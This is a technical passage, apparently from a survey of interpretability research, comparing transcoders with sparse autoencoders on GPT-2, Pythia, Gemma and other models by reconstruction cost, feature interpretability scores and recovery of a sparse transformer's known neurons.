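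The name "greater-than" may overstate what the circuit does. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 still predicts years after 32, using the same circuit. Hanna and colleagues could not rule out that the MLP layers work as a lookup table, storing which years come after each start year. A transcoder feature that responds to a range of start years and makes later years more likely would be consistent with either a lookup table or a more general comparison.

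A better test would change the input to the original MLP layer. For example, a researcher could replace the output of head 1 in layer 9 for the year 37 with its output for 60, and check whether the MLP layer's output changes in the directions and amounts that the transcoder features predict. If the predictions held for many pairs of years, the features would describe well how this layer responds to the start year, though the neurons could still reach the same result by different steps.

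### Later analyses of the circuit

Two papers from 2024 found other circuits for the task that work about as well, so a high score doesn't show that a circuit is the only one that works. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) found a significantly smaller circuit with a comparable probability difference. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) kept all the MLP layers and selected only attention heads. Its circuit scored 0.761, compared with 0.768 for the heads from the 2023 analysis with all the MLP layers kept. Because this method leaves the MLP layers whole, it can't show how they make the comparison.

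*What Survives Distillation?* (2026) reports that DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to imitate GPT-2's outputs, retains 87.7% of GPT-2's performance on this task. DistilGPT-2 has only six blocks, so it has no layer 9 and no head like the one Dunefsky and colleagues traced. A transcoder also learns by imitation, though of one layer rather than a whole model, so it too could match the original's outputs but compute them differently.

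*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small with 49,152 features per layer. The researchers chose influential features on the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", then measured each feature's effect on the end years for about 100 start years.

Some features looked much less like a comparison than those in the 2024 analysis:

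| Feature | Start years on which it has an effect | End years it favours |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | nearly all, with little difference between them | late ones, especially after 60 |
| 461858 | 6 to 14 | about 10 to 30 |
| 349410 | only 11 | around 11 |
| 402486 | below 27 | early ones |
| 399423 | odd ones | even ones |

Feature 425104 was the strongest contributor to the answer "18", but it favours 62 even when the start year is 90. Feature 349410 resembles an entry in a lookup table, and feature 402486 pushes towards early years, which works against the task. Feature 399423 is also active on the "and" in "pros and cons", so it may have more to do with contrasts than with dates.

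Some of this structure would hardly affect the probability difference. If a feature moves probability from 41 to 42 when the start year is 37, this score stays the same. The layer-10 features could therefore reproduce most of the score without reproducing the preference for even numbers.

Goodfire picked features on a single prompt, which favours features that happen to be active for 1711, and acknowledges that combining several prompts might give a cleaner circuit. Its features also write to several layers, and the attribution adds those contributions together. The differences from the 2024 analysis could come from these choices, from the wider cross-layer design, or from covering all the layers rather than just layer 10. With so many differences, we can't use either set of features to confirm that the other is the model's own method.

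## Reconstruction cost compared with sparse autoencoders

Even with all its features, the layer-10 transcoder scored below the original MLP layer on the greater-than task. An SAE on the same layer would lose accuracy too, because any sparse copy leaves something out. If transcoders lose no more than SAEs do, they provide fixed connections between features without further loss of accuracy. Studies have produced conflicting results on this, and much of the conflict comes from how researchers trained the two kinds of network and what they measured.

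### Copying an answer and computing it

An SAE on the MLP layer's output receives the same vector it has to produce. With no limit on active features, it could copy that vector perfectly using 1,536 features in GPT-2 small, one for the positive part and one for the negative part of each of the 768 coordinates. For example, the vector (3, −4) is 3 times (1, 0) plus 4 times (0, −1). All of the SAE's error therefore comes from the limit on active features and from imperfect training. A transcoder receives the layer's input and has to compute the output, which adds another source of error because a given number of ReLU features can only approximate the layer's function, even if all of them are active.

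An SAE has a different difficulty, so transcoders may not always have larger errors. The SAE receives the sum of everything the layer wrote and has to work out which few features make up that sum. For example, if one feature writes (1, 0) and another writes (0.8, 0.6), then when the output is (1, 0), its dot product with the second feature's direction gives a false reading of 0.8. The SAE can avoid this by giving the second feature a different encoder vector, such as (0, 1), but with more features than dimensions it can't cancel every false reading at once. A transcoder reads the layer's input instead, which may separate the same features better.

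A transcoder can therefore have a lower reconstruction error than an SAE, despite its harder task. In *Sparse Transformer*, for example, the transcoder's error was 0.010 and the SAE's was 0.038. The MLP layer in that experiment was itself a sparse network of the same width as the transcoder, so the transcoder could in principle have matched it exactly, which is not guaranteed for an ordinary MLP layer.

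### Squared error, loss and accumulated error

Researchers can measure the squared error at one layer, the loss increase from replacing that layer, or the damage from replacing many layers together. These measures can rank the same two networks differently. For example, suppose a layer's output is (3, 4) and later layers use only the first coordinate. A reconstruction of (3, 2) has a squared error of 4 but doesn't affect the later layers, while (2, 4) has a squared error of only 1 but changes the coordinate they use.

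Shi and colleagues describe a real case of this in SAEs. Activations varied widely along one direction, but after the first token of a text that direction barely affected the model's output. Ordinary training devotes features to such a direction because this reduces squared error. Braun and colleagues instead trained SAEs to preserve the model's output probabilities. At the same L0, these SAEs increased the model's loss less and had fewer features for the unimportant direction. However, their features varied from one training run to the next, and the modified model computed its outputs differently from the original.

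Loss also misses some changes, because it depends only on the probability of the token that actually comes next. If that token keeps a probability of 0.2 while the model's most likely token changes from "cat" to "dog", the loss stays the same. Some studies therefore use the KL divergence, which compares the model's full set of next-token probabilities before and after the replacement. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, researchers came to prefer transcoders to SAEs on MLP outputs partly because transcoders had a lower KL divergence at a similar FVU. The two measures can rank methods differently. In the same paper, pruned MLP layers corrected by a trained linear map beat transcoders on KL divergence but not on FVU.

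### The 2024 curves

Dunefsky and colleagues compared loss increases on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. For each model, they trained several transcoders and several SAEs with different values of λ. They plotted each one's L0 against the model's loss with that replacement in place, measured on 3.2 million tokens of web text.

The comparison needed several transcoders and several SAEs because a network with more active features usually has a smaller error, so a fair comparison holds L0, the average number of active features, fixed. Using the same λ for both doesn't give them the same L0. Suppose SAEs with an L0 of 40 and 80 raise the loss by 0.10 and 0.06, and a transcoder with an L0 of 60 raises it by 0.07. A straight line between the two SAEs gives an increase of 0.08 at an L0 of 60, so the transcoder is slightly better.

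On all three models, the transcoders did as well as the SAEs or better, and the gap seemed to widen on the larger models. But Dunefsky and colleagues chose the learning rate by trying several values on transcoders, then used the same value for the SAEs because they had limited compute. They did search separately for good values of λ, but changing λ only moves a network along its curve, so it doesn't make up for a poor learning rate that makes the whole curve worse.

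They acknowledge that better-tuned SAEs might have outperformed the transcoders, and their limitations section describes transcoders as about as unfaithful to the model as SAEs. That is the safer reading, since the curves are good evidence that a transcoder need not be much less faithful than an SAE, but weaker evidence that it is more faithful.

### The reversal on Gemma 2 2B

In August 2024, Lieberum and colleagues found the opposite on Gemma 2 2B. At the same L0, transcoders raised the loss more than SAEs trained on MLP outputs did, in layers throughout the model. They listed four possible explanations.

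One possible explanation is that transcoders don't scale as well as SAEs to larger models or newer designs. Size alone seems unlikely to be the cause, because Gemma 2 2B has about 2.6 billion parameters, less than twice as many as Pythia-1.4B, and the trend up to Pythia-1.4B had favoured transcoders.

The newer design is a more plausible cause, because Gemma 2 has gated MLP layers. A gated neuron's activation is σ(g) times u. If σ is a ReLU and (g, u) is (2, 2) on one token and (0, 4) on another, the neuron's activation is 4 on the first token and 0 on the second. A transcoder feature that reads g + u has the value 4 on both, so the transcoder needs more features to distinguish them. An SAE on the output avoids this problem because the layer has already multiplied σ(g) by u.

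Gemma 2 also rescales each MLP layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, which GPT-2 and Pythia do not. Gemma 3 has the same step, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* links it to Gemma 3 transcoders having a higher KL divergence than Llama and Qwen transcoders at a similar L0. The step may also affect SAEs, which the paper doesn't test in this way.

Another possible explanation is that JumpReLU helps SAEs more than it helps transcoders. Dunefsky and colleagues used ReLU for both, while Lieberum and colleagues used JumpReLU, so the two comparisons differ in activation function as well as model. Training SAEs and transcoders with each function on a single model would separate the two effects.

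Lieberum and colleagues also say there may be mistakes in the code for their own transcoders or for the earlier SAEs. Nobody can rule this out, but other groups have since found results in both directions, so the conflict no longer needs a coding mistake to explain it.

Their remaining explanation, already mentioned, is that training details differed, such as the learning rate and the handling of dead features. The tuning may also have favoured SAEs this time. Lieberum and colleagues trained their transcoders almost exactly as they trained their SAEs, with the same learning rate and the same width for the band around each JumpReLU threshold. They had chosen both values by testing SAEs at several layers and sites. In both studies, then, the kind of network that did better was the one used to tune at least some of the settings.

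### Loss increases with TopK

Paulo and colleagues trained SAEs, plain transcoders and skip transcoders on Pythia-160M, and SAEs and skip transcoders on three larger models. All of them used TopK with the same number of active features in each comparison, so whole curves of reconstruction against sparsity aren't needed to compare them. They trained each network on 8 billion tokens, with squared error as the loss.

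The table gives the percentage by which each replacement raised the language model's loss, measured on half a million tokens. For example, if the normal loss is 3.00, a 1.10% increase brings it to 3.033.

| Model | Features | Active per token | SAE | Plain transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 32 | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 64 | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
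| Pythia-410M | 65,536 | 32 | 0.49% | not reported | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 32 | 1.50% | not reported | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 32 | 1.60% | not reported | 0.53% |

The plain transcoder did worse than the SAE at both settings. In five of the six layers of Pythia-160M for which Paulo and colleagues give separate results, it had a larger loss increase than the SAE and explained between 1.6 and 3.2 percentage points less of the variance. In the first layer, the two tied on loss increase.

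The plain transcoder unexpectedly got worse with more active features. A transcoder with 64 active features should be able to reach at least as low a squared error as one with 32, since it could use the same features and give the extra ones almost no effect. Perhaps the squared error fell while the loss rose, or perhaps training went badly at that setting. Repeated training runs would help distinguish these explanations. Until then, the 1.46% figure is weak evidence that plain transcoders generally get worse as L0 rises.

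The skip transcoder does better because its extra matrix, W_skip, handles the roughly linear part of the layer's behaviour. If an MLP layer simply doubled its 768-number input, a plain transcoder with 32 active features would struggle to reproduce the output, but a skip transcoder could do it exactly, with W_skip equal to twice the identity matrix and no active features. For Gemma 2 2B, W_skip adds about 5 million weights to the roughly 604 million in the encoder and decoder.

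An SAE can't use a skip path, because it could then copy its input perfectly and would learn nothing. Everything an SAE reconstructs, apart from a constant, therefore goes through its features, while part of a skip transcoder's output bypasses them. This makes the skip transcoder's lower loss harder to interpret. A researcher could measure how much of the gain comes from the skip matrix by comparing the skip transcoder with a linear map that has no features. Paulo and colleagues suggest a comparison of this kind for future work.

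The largest gap in the table, on Gemma 2 2B, is the least trustworthy. In the four layers with detailed results, the SAEs explained only 16.5% to 21.6% of the variance, while the skip transcoders explained 67.1% to 81.7%. On Llama 3.2 1B the SAEs explained at least 57.8% in every layer listed, and on Pythia-160M at least 75.9%. An SAE with 131,072 features that misses about four fifths of the variance has probably trained badly. The comparison also has no plain transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, so it doesn't contradict what Lieberum and colleagues found on the same model.

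The detailed results also show how loosely squared error and loss are related:

- In layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, an SAE with an FVU of about 0.84 raised the loss by 1.1%. In layer 8 of Pythia-160M, an SAE with an FVU of about 0.12 raised it by the same 1.1%.
- In layer 12 of Llama 3.2 1B, the skip transcoder explained 77.0% of the variance and the SAE 71.1%, but both raised the loss by 2.0%. (The Llama figures all come in steps of half a percentage point, which may hide a small difference.)

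The table from Paulo and colleagues also omits the loss with the layer's output fixed at its average, which Dunefsky and colleagues used as a reference point. Without that figure, the table doesn't show how much of each layer's contribution is preserved.

### Newer comparisons

The cleanest recent comparison is in *DifFRACT* (2026), which studies FLUX.1 [schnell], a transformer that generates images from text by removing noise over several steps. Some of its blocks process the image and the text in separate streams, each with its own MLP layer. *DifFRACT* compares transcoders and SAEs trained on both streams in an early, a middle and a late block, which makes six comparisons with three networks of each kind. The transcoders predicted the MLP's output from its input, while the SAEs reconstructed the output from the output itself. The architecture and training setup were otherwise identical,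 and both kinds of network also received the current noise-removal step.

In all six comparisons, the transcoders' normalised squared error was about the same as the SAEs' at equal L0, or slightly lower. Unequal tuning is less of a worry here than in the 2024 studies, though the best settings for the two tasks may still differ. These comparisons measure only squared error, so they don't show how either replacement would affect the pictures. They are still evidence that computing the output need not produce more error than copying it, even in a model trained for a real task.

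The most obvious source of newer figures for language models is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) released in December 2025. It contains SAEs and transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), shows that adding a skip path lowers the FVU of both transcoders and cross-layer transcoders at a given L0. It doesn't compare transcoders with SAEs on MLP outputs, so it doesn't explain the reversal on Gemma 2.

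The release would make such a comparison fairly easy. Its SAEs and transcoders come in the same two widths, about 16,000 and 256,000 features, and have the same two L0 targets, 10 and 100. The sparsity penalty grows with the square of L0's distance from the target, so networks with the same target should end up with a similar L0. The transcoders also come with and without a skip path, so the comparison could measure its effect separately.

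One complication is that McDougall and colleagues finetuned a few of the networks to preserve the model's predictions as well as the activations. The finetuning loss is

(MSE + αβ · KL) / (1 + β)

where MSE is the squared error, KL is the KL divergence and β sets the balance between them. The factor α is MSE divided by KL, which brings the two terms to the same scale. If the squared error is 0.2 and the KL divergence is 0.05, α is 4 and the KL term also counts as 0.2. With β = 1, the two terms then have equal weight. This training directly targets the damage to the model's predictions, so a fair comparison of loss increases would have to use it for both kinds of network or for neither.

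### Replacing every MLP layer

All these comparisons replace or reconstruct one layer at a time, but tracing a circuit through a whole model requires a transcoder in every layer. If the increases in loss added up, replacing all 12 MLP layers of Pythia-160M with plain transcoders that each raise the loss by 1.23% would raise it by about 15%. The actual increase could be larger, because each transcoder after the first receives inputs containing errors that were absent from its training inputs. In GPT-2 small, replacing the MLP layers before layer 8 cut the citation feature's activation by 61%.

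Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers of their 18-layer research model with a cross-layer transcoder. The largest version had an average normalised error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. The modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. The original model had answered these prompts correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the predictions would probably match more often on ordinary text. Using ordinary transcoders with the same total number of features produced fewer matches.

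The same researchers measured how much of a prediction their circuit graphs can trace back to the prompt. They scaled the contributions to each node so that their sizes add up to 1, then calculated two scores. The completeness score is the share of these contributions that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight on the nodes that matter most for the prediction. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the prediction that traces back to the prompt's tokens. Error nodes have no inputs, so influence that starts at one doesn't count toward the replacement score.

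| | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Ordinary transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are nearly equal, so ordinary transcoders don't lose much more influence at each step, but they need more steps. Ameisen and colleagues give an average path length of 3.7 for ordinary transcoders and 2.3 for the cross-layer transcoder. If 78% of the influence remains after each step of an ordinary transcoder's path, 0.78^3.7, or about 0.40, is left at the end. The same estimate for the cross-layer transcoder is 0.80^2.3, or about 0.60. Both estimates are close to the measured replacement scores, so longer paths probably explain most of the gap between those scores. However, the cross-layer transcoder's paths may be shorter partly because they skip steps that the original model takes.

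Replacement scores also tend to be lower for larger models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports median scores of 0.62 for transcoders on Gemma 3 1B, 0.56 on the 4B model, 0.50 on the 12B and 0.49 on the 27B. The largest of these models has 62 layers and the smallest has 26, which gives errors more chances to build up. However, all four sets of transcoders have about 262,000 features per layer, so those for the larger models are also narrower relative to the layers they replace. (The prompts differ from those of Ameisen and colleagues, so these scores are not comparable with the ones in the table.)

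None of this shows that transcoders accumulate more error than SAEs. When SAEs replace the output of every MLP layer, the original layers still run, though on slightly wrong inputs, whereas transcoders replace the MLP computation itself. Errors may therefore build up differently, and only an experiment that uses each kind of network at many layers could show which accumulates more error.

### Which cost claims hold

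| Study | Model | Training | Measure | Transcoder's cost compared with the SAE's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunefsky | GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B | ReLU, learning rate tuned on transcoders | loss increase | equal or lower |
| Lieberum | Gemma 2 2B | JumpReLU, settings tuned on SAEs | loss increase | higher |
| Paulo, plain | Pythia-160M | TopK | loss increase and FVU | higher |
| Paulo, skip | Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M, Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 2 2B | TopK | loss increase | lower |
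| *DifFRACT* | FLUX.1 [schnell] | same setup for both | squared error | equal or slightly lower |

Judging by the Pythia results, the most likely cause of the disagreement is the training method. Plain transcoders did worse than SAEs on Pythia-160M with TopK, but at least as well on Pythia-410M with ReLU. The two models belong to the same family and differ only modestly in size, and gating can't explain the result because neither has gated MLP layers. That explanation fits the suggestion that newer activation functions help SAEs more than transcoders. Gating may still have hurt transcoders on Gemma 2.

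A general claim that plain transcoders reconstruct at least as well as SAEs is therefore too strong. It holds for the ReLU networks of 2024, with the reservation about tuning, and for squared error on one image model, but it fails for the JumpReLU networks on Gemma 2 2B and the TopK networks on Pythia-160M. Results from four language models support the claim that skip transcoders reconstruct better than SAEs, but the Gemma 2 baseline is poor and a dense matrix does part of the reconstruction.

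On Pythia-160M with 32 active features, the plain transcoder and the SAE each raise the loss by more than 1%, and the transcoder's increase is only 0.13 percentage points larger. A researcher who needs fixed connections between features therefore loses little accuracy by choosing a transcoder at that setting. For someone who only wants to break down a single layer's output, these results give no clear reason to prefer a plain transcoder to an SAE.

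## Whether transcoder features are easier to interpret

Researchers replace an MLP layer with a transcoder because they expect its features to be easier to understand than the layer's neurons. "Interpretable" can mean at least three different things here:

- A person who reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly sees a pattern in them.
- A written explanation of the feature predicts which other text activates it.
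- The feature corresponds to a unit that the network really uses in its computation.

A feature can meet one of these standards and fail the others. Suppose a feature's strongest examples are all the word "goal" in football reports, but it activates more often, and weakly, on "goal" in business plans. A reader sees a clear pattern in the strongest examples, but the explanation "goals in football" is wrong for most of the text that activates the feature. The network may also compute with two different units, one for the word "goal" and one for sport.

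### Patterns in the strongest examples

Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random features from a transcoder for layer 15 of Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE on the same layer's MLP inputs. They collected each feature's strongest examples from web text, shuffled the 100 features, and judged each one without knowing which network it came from.

| | Transcoder | SAE on MLP inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pattern | 41 | 38 |
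| Possible pattern | 8 | 8 |
| No pattern | 1 | 4 |

This difference is weak evidence that transcoder features are easier to interpret. With samples of 50, a result of 41 against 38 is compatible with anything from a 10-percentage-point advantage for the SAE to a 22-point advantage for the transcoder (95% confidence interval). If the two networks were equally good, the five features without a pattern would split 4 to 1 or more unevenly over a third of the time. The test also covers only one layer of one model. Dunefsky and colleagues conclude that transcoder features are "approximately as interpretable" as SAE features, and these results don't support a stronger conclusion.

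The number of features that seemed to fire on a single token, whatever the context, may be more informative. There were 16 among the SAE features and six among the transcoder features, and chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time. Such features are the easiest to recognise, so the transcoder did as well as the SAE with more of the harder ones. Of its clear features, 35 depended on context, compared with 22 of the SAE's. The SAE may have more single-token features because it has to reconstruct the whole MLP input, including the token's identity, while a transcoder needs only the information that affects the layer's output.

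Judging features only by their strongest examples is lenient and may fail to separate transcoder features from the neurons they are meant to improve on. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that, on Gemma 3 4B, the strongest activations of ordinary neurons were about as easy to tell apart as those of transcoder features. The neurons fell behind only when the examples came from the whole range of activations. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, show a skip-transcoder feature whose strong activations fall on documentation inside Python code, while its weak ones fall on unrelated kinds of text.

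### Explanations that predict activations

Nobody can read examples for every feature of a transcoder with 100,000 features, so researchers give the job to language models. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a pipeline in which one model writes an explanation of a feature and another uses it to predict the feature's activations on other text. The 2025 comparison of SAEs and transcoders by Paulo and colleagues used this pipeline. Llama 3.1 70B read 40 short passages for each feature, four from each tenth of its activations, and wrote an explanation. The same model then produced three scores:

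- **Detection.** The model reads 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 that don't, and uses the explanation to sort them.
- **Fuzzing.** The model reads passages with certain tokens marked, and judges whether the marks are on tokens that activate the feature.
- **Simulation.** The model predicts how strongly the feature is active on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

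Guessing gives 50% on detection and fuzzing, and 0 on simulation.

Fuzzing and detection can score the same explanation differently. Suppose a feature fires on "the", but only in legal contracts, and the explanation mentions only the word "the". The explanation scores high on fuzzing because the marks on "the" are right, but low on detection because many of the passages that don't activate the feature also contain "the". In the 2024 study by Paulo and colleagues, people rated 81 explanations, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection.

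All three scores concern when a feature fires, not what it does to the model's output. The same study describes an SAE feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6, because the text that activates it has no simple description. The difference between when a feature fires and what it does could matter a good deal for transcoders, since a transcoder feature's encoder and decoder vectors can point in quite different directions.

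These are the average scores from the 2025 comparison, with 32 features active per token:

| Model | Network | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | SAE | 74.6% | 70.2% | 0.28 |
| Pythia-160M | plain transcoder | 85.4% | 78.7% | 0.46 |
| Pythia-160M | skip transcoder | 86.4% | 80.9% | 0.47 |
| Pythia-410M | SAE | 78.4% | 72.7% | 0.35 |
| Pythia-410M | skip transcoder | 89.5% | 83.8% | 0.51 |
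| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 77.2% | 71.7% | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | skip transcoder | 85.7% | 79.4% | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 80.5% | 75.8% | 0.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B | skip transcoder | 84.6% | 79.6% | 0.44 |

On Pythia-160M, the plain transcoder reduced fuzzing errors from 25.4% to 14.6%. The fuzzing and detection scores are averages over about 500 features per network, so sampling error can't explain a gap this large. The explanations of transcoder features were also more accurate on weak activations and produced fewer false positives. These results are much stronger evidence for transcoders than the 50-feature rating.

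The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they use different SAEs. The SAEs in the table were trained on the MLP layer's output, while the one in the blind rating was trained on its input, which is also what a transcoder takes. The 2024 study found that SAEs on the residual stream score slightly better than SAEs on MLP outputs. Some of the transcoder's advantage may therefore come from using the MLP layer's input, and an SAE trained on that input might have scored closer to the transcoder. Scoring such an SAE with the same pipeline would show whether it does.

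A high score also doesn't mean that a network is accurate. The Gemma 2 2B SAE has the best fuzzing score of the four SAEs in the table, despite its very poor reconstruction.

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested how reliable the scores are. They scored SAE features on two models while changing the text corpus, the random choice of examples, the model that wrote the explanations, and the wording of the explanations. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the differences between SAE designs did. Fuzzing was unreliable under every change, even when only the wording of an explanation changed. Detection was the most stable score.

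This makes it risky to compare scores from different papers, or to select individual features by their scores. It is less of a problem for the 2025 comparison, which used the same pipeline for each model's SAEs and transcoders. Average scores were also much steadier than those of individual features, and transcoders scored higher on both detection and fuzzing.

Another problem is that a plain average gives rare and common features equal weight. Suppose 99 features each fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, while one fires on half of all tokens and scores 0.5. The plain average is 0.90, but weighting each feature by how often it fires lowers the average to 0.57. Quirke and colleagues found this problem with binary skip transcoders, whose activations can only be 0 or 1. These matched or beat ordinary skip transcoders on the plain average but often did worse on the weighted one, because a few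 uninterpretable features were active on a very large share of tokens. Weighting seems unlikely to reverse the result of the comparison between SAEs and transcoders, since the transcoders in that comparison had, if anything, fewer very frequent features.

This pipeline provides only indirect evidence on how transcoder features compare with neurons. The 2024 study found that neurons scored well below SAE features, even when it counted only the most active neurons on each token. Transcoder features outscored SAE features, so they would probably outscore neurons too.

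### Absorption and sparse probing

Paulo and colleagues also ran two tests in which transcoders showed no consistent advantage.

Feature absorption happens when a general feature stays inactive on some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature is active instead. If an SAE has a feature for words starting with L and another for "lion", the general feature may stay inactive on "lion", because training favors using one feature over two. The explanation "words starting with L" is then wrong for "lion". On Pythia-160M, absorption scores were lower (better) for the plain transcoder than for the SAE in two of six layers and higher in four. The margins of error are very wide. In layer 4, for example, the SAE scored 19.3 ± 18.7 and the transcoder 62.2 ± 26.2. Paulo and colleagues describe the two sets of scores as similar but noisy, but the Pythia results are equally consistent with a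 real disadvantage for transcoders.

Sparse probing measures how well a few features can classify text, for instance by sentiment or language. Averaged over the six Pythia-160M layers, the scores were 67.1 for the SAE, 68.1 for the plain transcoder and 70.0 for the skip transcoder. On Gemma 2 2B, the SAE scored higher than the transcoder in all three layers with scores for both. Even a tie is a respectable result for transcoders, because they aren't trained to preserve information that the MLP layer doesn't use.

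### Rewriting a layer in plain English

If explanations capture what features respond to, we should be able to use them to run the model. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tried this on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using a skip transcoder with 32,768 features, 32 of which are active on each token.

Paulo and Belrose replaced the transcoder's encoder with Llama 3 8B. For each prompt and each feature, they gave Llama the text and the feature's explanation, and it predicted how active the feature would be on the last token, on a ten-point scale. They then adjusted the predictions so that each feature would be active about as often and as strongly as it actually was, kept the 32 largest for each prompt, and passed them to the transcoder's decoder. With 10,000 prompts, this took about 327 million predictions.

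The unmodified model had a loss of 3.19 on these prompts. Paulo and Belrose describe the damage by finding earlier versions of Pythia-160M, saved during its training, with a similar loss:

| Version of the layer | Comparable to a model trained on |
|---|---|
| Real transcoder | 25% of the data |
| All activations predicted from explanations | 10–15% of the data |
| Output set to zero | about the same as with predicted activations |
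| Predictions without the adjustment | almost no data |

The explanations were therefore barely better than nothing. Replacing only some of the features with predictions didn't help much either. When Paulo and Belrose chose those features at random, using the predictions did more harm than setting the features to zero.

The main cause was false positives. When a feature was inactive, its explanation led to the correct prediction about 80% of the time on average. Each token has about 32,700 inactive features, so a 20% error rate produces more than 6,500 false positives, alongside 32 real activations. The adjustment removes most of the false positives, but also many of the correct predictions.

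Detection scores hide this problem because half of the test passages activate the feature. Suppose an explanation gives the right answer for 80% of active cases and 80% of inactive ones, so its detection score is 80%. If the feature is active on one token in a thousand, 100,000 tokens contain 100 active ones. The explanation correctly picks out 80 of them but also wrongly picks out 19,980 inactive tokens, so only about 0.4% of its positive predictions are right. An explanation can therefore score 80% or even 90% and still be far too vague to stand in for the feature.

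An SAE on the residual stream gave a similar result, so the experiment isn't evidence against transcoders in particular. It also doesn't show that the features can't be explained, because each explanation was a single short sentence and the model applying it was small even for its time. More detailed explanations and a stronger model might do considerably better.

### Units that the network really uses

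An explanation can perfectly predict when a feature activates even if the model never learned anything that corresponds to that feature. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. On the largest, Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing scores were similar to those for the trained model. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared.

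A random network still responds differently to different tokens, so an SAE trained on it can find features for individual tokens, which are easy to explain. The features from random models did tend to fire on one or a few tokens, while those from trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. The experiment tested only SAEs, but a transcoder's fuzzing score is vulnerable to the same problem.

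High scores don't show that features matter for the model's performance, either. Quirke and colleagues sorted features into groups by fuzzing score, with about the same total number of activations in each group, and removed one group at a time. Nearly all the groups had the same effect on the loss, but two groups with very high scores had a larger effect.

Researchers can directly check whether a method finds a network's own units only if they already know those units. *Sparse Transformer* provides such a network, a five-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight largest activations on each token, so the layer's output is a sum of at most eight known vectors.

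The neurons are also interpretable. In a test similar to detection, explanations of them reached an accuracy of 0.866, compared with 0.605 for a model with dense MLP layers and the same loss. One neuron responds to loud noises, and another to the moral at the end of a story. A median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce at least 95% of the probability that the model gave to its predicted word, which is good evidence that the model uses these neurons.

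The study trained a transcoder and an SAE on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features and eight active at a time. It then scored each neuron by the cosine similarity between its output vector and the most similar decoder vector. If a neuron's output vector is (1, 0) and the nearest decoder vectors are (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), its score is 0.8.

| | Transcoder | SAE on MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the true output vectors | 0.709 | 0.465 |
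| Normalised squared error | 0.010 | 0.038 |

Random directions would score about 0.24 in a space of this size, so both methods recovered real structure, and the transcoder recovered considerably more. But its recovery was far from complete, since an average cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. The transcoder could have found many neurons exactly and missed others, or found most of them only roughly. It did less well on the neurons' input vectors, averaging 0.564.

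*Sparse Transformer* offers two replies to the objection that a model built this way favours the transcoder, which has the same form as the layer it imitates. First, the set-up also suits the SAE, because the layer's output is the kind of sparse sum that an SAE looks for. Second, the transcoder still did better when its form no longer matched the layer's. With four active features, the similarity was 0.661 for the transcoder and 0.378 for the SAE, and with 16 it was 0.720 and 0.469. The transcoder also did better under two other sparsity methods.

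These replies only partly answer the objection. An SAE's decoder could hold the true vectors, but its encoder has to tell 8,192 overlapping directions apart in 256 dimensions. The transcoder avoids this problem because each neuron detects a single direction in the layer's input. Changing the number of active features doesn't remove this advantage. In an ordinary model, the useful units may be harder to read from the input, particularly if several neurons jointly compute each one.

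The result therefore supports the claim that if an MLP layer consists of sparse units that each detect one direction, a transcoder recovers them better than an SAE trained on the layer's output. It doesn't show that ordinary MLP layers consist of such units. The study also included a dense layer trained to imitate the sparse one, in which each neuron mixes roughly 150 of the original units. Training a transcoder and an SAE on that dense layer would be a harder test of whether either can recover the original units. Recovering units after this compression is much closer to what researchers hope transcoders do in ordinary models.

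No one knows the true units of a full-size language model, so transcoder features can't be checked against them. A weaker check is whether a second training run finds the same features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that it doesn't for most transcoder features that don't match an MLP neuron.

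## Transcoder features and the MLP's own neurons

The usual case for transcoders is that neurons are polysemantic, so a circuit made of neurons would be large and unreadable, and researchers therefore need to learn new units. If neuron circuits are small, or if neurons are easy to interpret in the cases that matter, there is less reason to accept a transcoder's errors and the effort of training it. Recent studies have tested this by applying the same methods to neurons as to learned features, and the neurons did much better than most researchers expected.

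### Small circuits made of neurons

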